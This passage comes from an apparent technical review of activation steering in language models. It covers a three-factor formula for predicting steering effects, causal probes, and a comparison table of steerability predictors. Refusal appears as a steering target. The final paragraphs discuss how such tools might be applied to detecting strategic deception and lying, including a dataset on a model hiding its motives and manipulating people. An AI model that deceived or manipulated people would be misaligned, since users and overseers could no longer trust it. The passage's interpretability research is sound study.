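In the last row, the score of "cannot" doesn't change, but its probability falls because the score of "will" rises. The third row shows that the three factors aren't independent. Making refusal improbable lowers all of them, because each depends on the model's probabilities.

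Capacity is also related to side effects, because the Kullback–Leibler divergence that the push causes on that prompt is approximately half the square of strength times capacity. If we compare directions at the same divergence on the same prompt, capacity cancels out, and only responsiveness and alignment matter. More strength can therefore make up for low capacity as long as the approximation holds, but it can't correct negative alignment.

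### Fifty concepts in four models

Shafran and Geva measured the factors for 50 concepts from AxBench in Gemma-2-9B, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen-2.5-7B and Mistral-7B. GPT-4.1-mini completed each of 304 sentence openings once for each concept and once neutrally. A concept's tokens were those that appeared in its completions but never in the neutral ones. This rough definition can include incidental words.

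In a typical context, the models' sensitivity was spread over the equivalent of only 23 to 47 directions, about 1% of the residual stream's dimensions, and these directions changed with the context. At equal length, differences of means had 90.4% more capacity than random directions and 26.4% more than linear probes. Their advantage over probes helps explain why they usually steer better, but it is too small to explain the large gap in AxBench by itself.

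Every method is limited by how readily the model's output can be shifted. As long as the text stayed fluent, about 94.5% of the probability added by steering went to tokens that were already in the top 2.5% beforehand. Random directions showed the same pattern, so the limit seems to come mainly from the context. Steering a model to refuse is much easier when a refusal is already a plausible continuation.

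Alignment varies so much between contexts that no single direction is best for a concept in all of them. Shafran and Geva computed the best local direction for each concept in each of eight neutral texts. In most models, a concept's directions from different texts had an average cosine below 0.2. When they used the best direction from one text in a second text, it had at most 40% of the alignment of the second text's own best direction, and less than 10% in early layers.

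One example uses the prompt "Box A is blue. Box B is green. Box A's color is" and a difference-of-means direction for green. The last token had the highest capacity, but its alignment was only 0.14, compared with 0.88 at the earlier word "green". Steering at "green" had 3.2 times the predicted effect on the answer, so always steering at the last token would have missed the better position.

To test the factors together, Shafran and Geva steered 16,000 passages of web text and sorted the results by whether each factor was in its top or bottom quarter. Compared with cases where all three were high, low capacity reduced the effect by 84% and low responsiveness reduced it by 95%. Low alignment could reverse it. Because the small-push formula multiplies the three factors, some loss is expected when one is low, so the result mainly shows that the formula remains useful for actual interventions.

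Using the formula to choose where to steer is a more demanding test. Before the model generated each token, Shafran and Geva computed the predicted effect of steering at every earlier token, then steered only the quarter with the highest predicted effect. This beat steering a random quarter in 19 of 20 combinations of model and layer, by 44.2% on average. The procedure requires a lot of computation because the derivatives must be recomputed for every token the model generates.

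### Probes confined to sensitive directions

Shafran and Geva used the same analysis to try to improve probes. They averaged the model's sensitivity over the training texts for a concept and kept the 128 directions with the highest capacity. They then trained a logistic probe with its weights restricted to the span of those directions, which they called a causal probe.

| Model | Median improvement in steering over an ordinary probe |
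|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 118% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 57% |
| Mistral-7B | 23% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 17% |

Median detection accuracy fell only from 93.8% to 90.4%. Most of the improvement came from stronger expression of the concept, with little change in fluency.

However, the gain is over a weak baseline. Causal probes often steered only about as well as the difference of means, which requires no derivatives. Their main advantage is that one direction can both detect and steer reasonably well. Some of the improvement might also come from the probe having fewer dimensions to overfit, much as a heavier penalty moved Sadeghi and Becker's detectors toward the difference of means. Testing a probe confined to the 128 leading principal components would help show how much of the improvement comes from having fewer dimensions.

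### Choosing a predictor

Dictionary features need a different predictor, because their directions don't come from contrast pairs. In *Look Before You Steer*, Khan, Channawar and colleagues (2026) looked for the smallest strength at which steering with a feature raised a model's refusal rate by 10 percentage points. Features whose decoder columns lay close to many others usually needed less strength, perhaps because steering along one also activates its neighbors. The rank correlation between closeness and required strength reached −0.546 in Gemma-2-9B but only −0.266 in Llama-3.1-8B, and it weakened in the deepest layers. Closeness could therefore rank features roughly but couldn't predict the strength each one needed. The comparison also left out features with little effect on the output, which Khan and colleagues had already removed.

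*When is Your LLM Steerable?* (2026) trains a classifier on activations from the first few tokens of a steered answer to predict how the full answer will turn out. The classifier detected 87 to 93% of the cases in which steering was too strong. This avoids generating the full answer, but a researcher can't use it to choose which direction to try first, because it works only once steering has begun.

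| Predictor | What it needs | Main test | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directional agreement | Contrast pairs | 36 multiple-choice behaviors, one model | Choosing between prompt formats |
| Separability, d′ | Contrast pairs | Layer choice for five behaviors, three models | Individual answers in free text |
| Logit-lens accuracy, A_lin | Prompts with one correct token | 24 two-answer concepts, five models | Most behaviors; the shift from chat to agents |
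| Capacity, responsiveness and alignment | A direction, a list of tokens and the model's derivatives | 50 concepts, four models | Concepts without characteristic tokens; large pushes |
| Crowding of decoder columns | A dictionary | Refusal features, four models | Deep layers; exact strengths |
| Early activations while steering | The start of a steered answer and labeled outcomes | Classifying steering outcomes | Any choice made before steering |

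Only the three-factor formula can score any direction on a given prompt, so it is the most useful for comparing extraction methods. It favors the difference of means over an ordinary probe. Directional agreement and d′ indicate when a difference of means is likely to work, but not whether another method would work better. A high A_lin also favors the difference of means. For concepts the model represents but the output layer can't read, the paper suggests dictionary features but didn't test them.

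The tests of directional agreement, d′, A_lin and the three factors didn't cover strategic deception or emergent misalignment. The closest case is one of Braun's datasets, in which the model is asked whether it would hide its motives and manipulate people to reach a goal, but choosing an answer to that question is very different from deceiving someone.

The three-factor formula would be hard to apply to lies because lies have no fixed set of tokens. "Yes" can be honest in one conversation and dishonest in another, so the list r would have to change with the facts. Directional agreement and d′ would be easy to compute from pairs of honest and dishonest instructions like those used for Apollo's deception probe. But if every pair repeated the same two instructions, agreement would probably be high even if the direction represented only the instruction. High agreement would therefore be weak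 evidence that steering could make a model more honest.
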